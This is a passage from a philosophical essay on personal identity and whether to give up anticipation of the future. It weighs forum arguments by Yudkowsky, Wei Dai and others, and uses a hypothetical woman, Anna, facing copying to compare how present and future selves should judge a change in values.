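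Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't discarded anything and still cared about continuity. He now looked for it in causes or patterns instead of particles, because the idea of particles with lasting identities had turned out to be nonsense. He also denied that this was purely a matter of values. After stepping into a transporter, he would either see the next moment or see nothing, as if he had died in a car crash, and he wanted to know which. He admitted he was confused about this. Dai suggested asking about other people instead, to set aside one's own expectations. Yudkowsky replied that what he wants for others also depends on what they will experience. Dai thought the answer would then depend on how one defines a person, much as the puzzle about a tree falling in an empty forest depends on how one defines sound.

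Tyrrell McAllister, another reader, argued that a person could consistently stop caring about physical continuity and go on caring about pain. Neither is fundamental, he thought, but pain may still reduce to an arrangement of particles, while some talk of physical continuity doesn't correspond to anything. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that continuity can't consist in particles keeping their identities, so it might still consist in something else.

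McAllister's distinction is useful because it separates different parts of anticipation. Anna's thought "The woman in the chair at nine will be in pain, and her experience will continue mine" probably corresponds to something in the world. But if the machine has yet to copy her and she already knows everything it will do, "Exactly one of these two women will be me, and I don't know which" may not. She can drop the second thought and keep the first, a partial translation that leaves her ordinary life almost unchanged.

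Some of Dai's readers asked what people valued about physical continuity. One suggested identifying and keeping the features that had made people apply the old concept or, more dangerously, asking what the concept was good for. This reader cared about continuity partly because there is no use making lunch plans with someone who will forget them, and a psychological link would be enough for making such plans. Another reader had never minded teleporters, or had stopped minding them very young, and thought *Star Trek* was probably the reason. Someone else remarked that the show's writers seemed to see nothing wrong with teleportation. Carl Shulman replied that viewers take the teleporter for instant travel and would react very differently if it slowly burned the original to ashes and grew a copy in a vat. So people may not know what they value until they have seen the unattractive version too,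 and someone who asks Anna whether she would miss anticipation should describe the losses as vividly as the gains.

### Who judges the loss?

Another of Dai's readers imagined an offer from a neurosurgeon, who could turn Anna into a perfect reasoner that does everything possible to further her values, without bias or weakness of will. The only drawback is that she would no longer be conscious. Nobody would complain afterwards, and Leo would have an excellent guardian, but most people would still refuse. We can explain what is wrong with accepting if we judge the offer by what Anna values before the operation, but not if we ask only the person who leaves the operating theatre.

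But Anna's judgement before the change can also be mistaken. If she is attached to anticipation only because she is confused about it, the later Anna may know something the earlier Anna doesn't, so Yudkowsky's question is fair. How much the later judgement should count seems to depend on how she came to make it. She is better informed than she was if she stopped missing anticipation because she learned something, but if a surgeon removed the longing, she wouldn't miss anticipation even if it was worth keeping.

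A better-informed person still has to decide what to make of the facts. A forum member compared learning that the self is an illusion to learning that an oasis is a mirage. The discovery would disappoint a thirsty traveller but might delight a student of optics, because they wanted different things.

*Choosing for Changing Selves I* proposes counting the judgements of all a person's selves. Anna's present self decides on behalf of her past and future selves too, and will soon hand over to the next one. She therefore has to consider their values, although she may perhaps give her own a bit more weight.

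Suppose Anna now rates a life with anticipation 8 out of 10 and a life without it 5. If she lets anticipation go, her values will change and she will rate her new life 9. With a weight of w on her present judgement and 1 − w on her later one, letting go scores 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w. Keeping anticipation scores 8 both now and later, because her values won't change. So she should let it go only if w is below ¼. If she gives her present values at least half the weight, she should keep it. If each of her next forty years counts as a separate self with equal weight, she should let it go. The choice therefore depends on how we count selves over a lifetime, which is no easier than counting copies.

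This method has another weakness. The later Anna who rates her life a 9 exists only if the present Anna creates her, and a surgeon could always offer to create an Anna who would rate it a 10. It seems reasonable to count later judgements only when the person reached them through learning or experience, which means asking again how the change came about.

Anna has a reason to wait, because letting go of anticipation could be a mistake she can't undo. Dai advised people to keep all their apparent values until they understand ontological crises better, because someone who wrongly discards a value may be unable to recover it after living without it for long enough. If Anna wrongly keeps anticipation for ten years, she will have felt unnecessary dread but can still let it go, whereas if she wrongly lets it go, she may no longer want it back. This argument would be weaker if she had to decide about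 copying next week, since keeping anticipation could then lead her into a mistake just as permanent.

The methods also differ in how far Anna can undo them. If Sotala is right, a sense of self that has faded through argument or meditation tends to grow back. It might not grow back after brain surgery, and Dai said he would definitely want to make such a decision consciously. Another of Yudkowsky's correspondents described a shortcut that might be irreversible. It would first take away a person's grasp of anticipation. Once they understood the truth, the correspondent promised, they would find it hard to remember why the idea had ever seemed coherent. Someone replied that they would take the shortcut. Anna can begin more safely by making decisions according to her written rule for a year, while still picturing whatever she likes. If she hates it, she can drop the rule.
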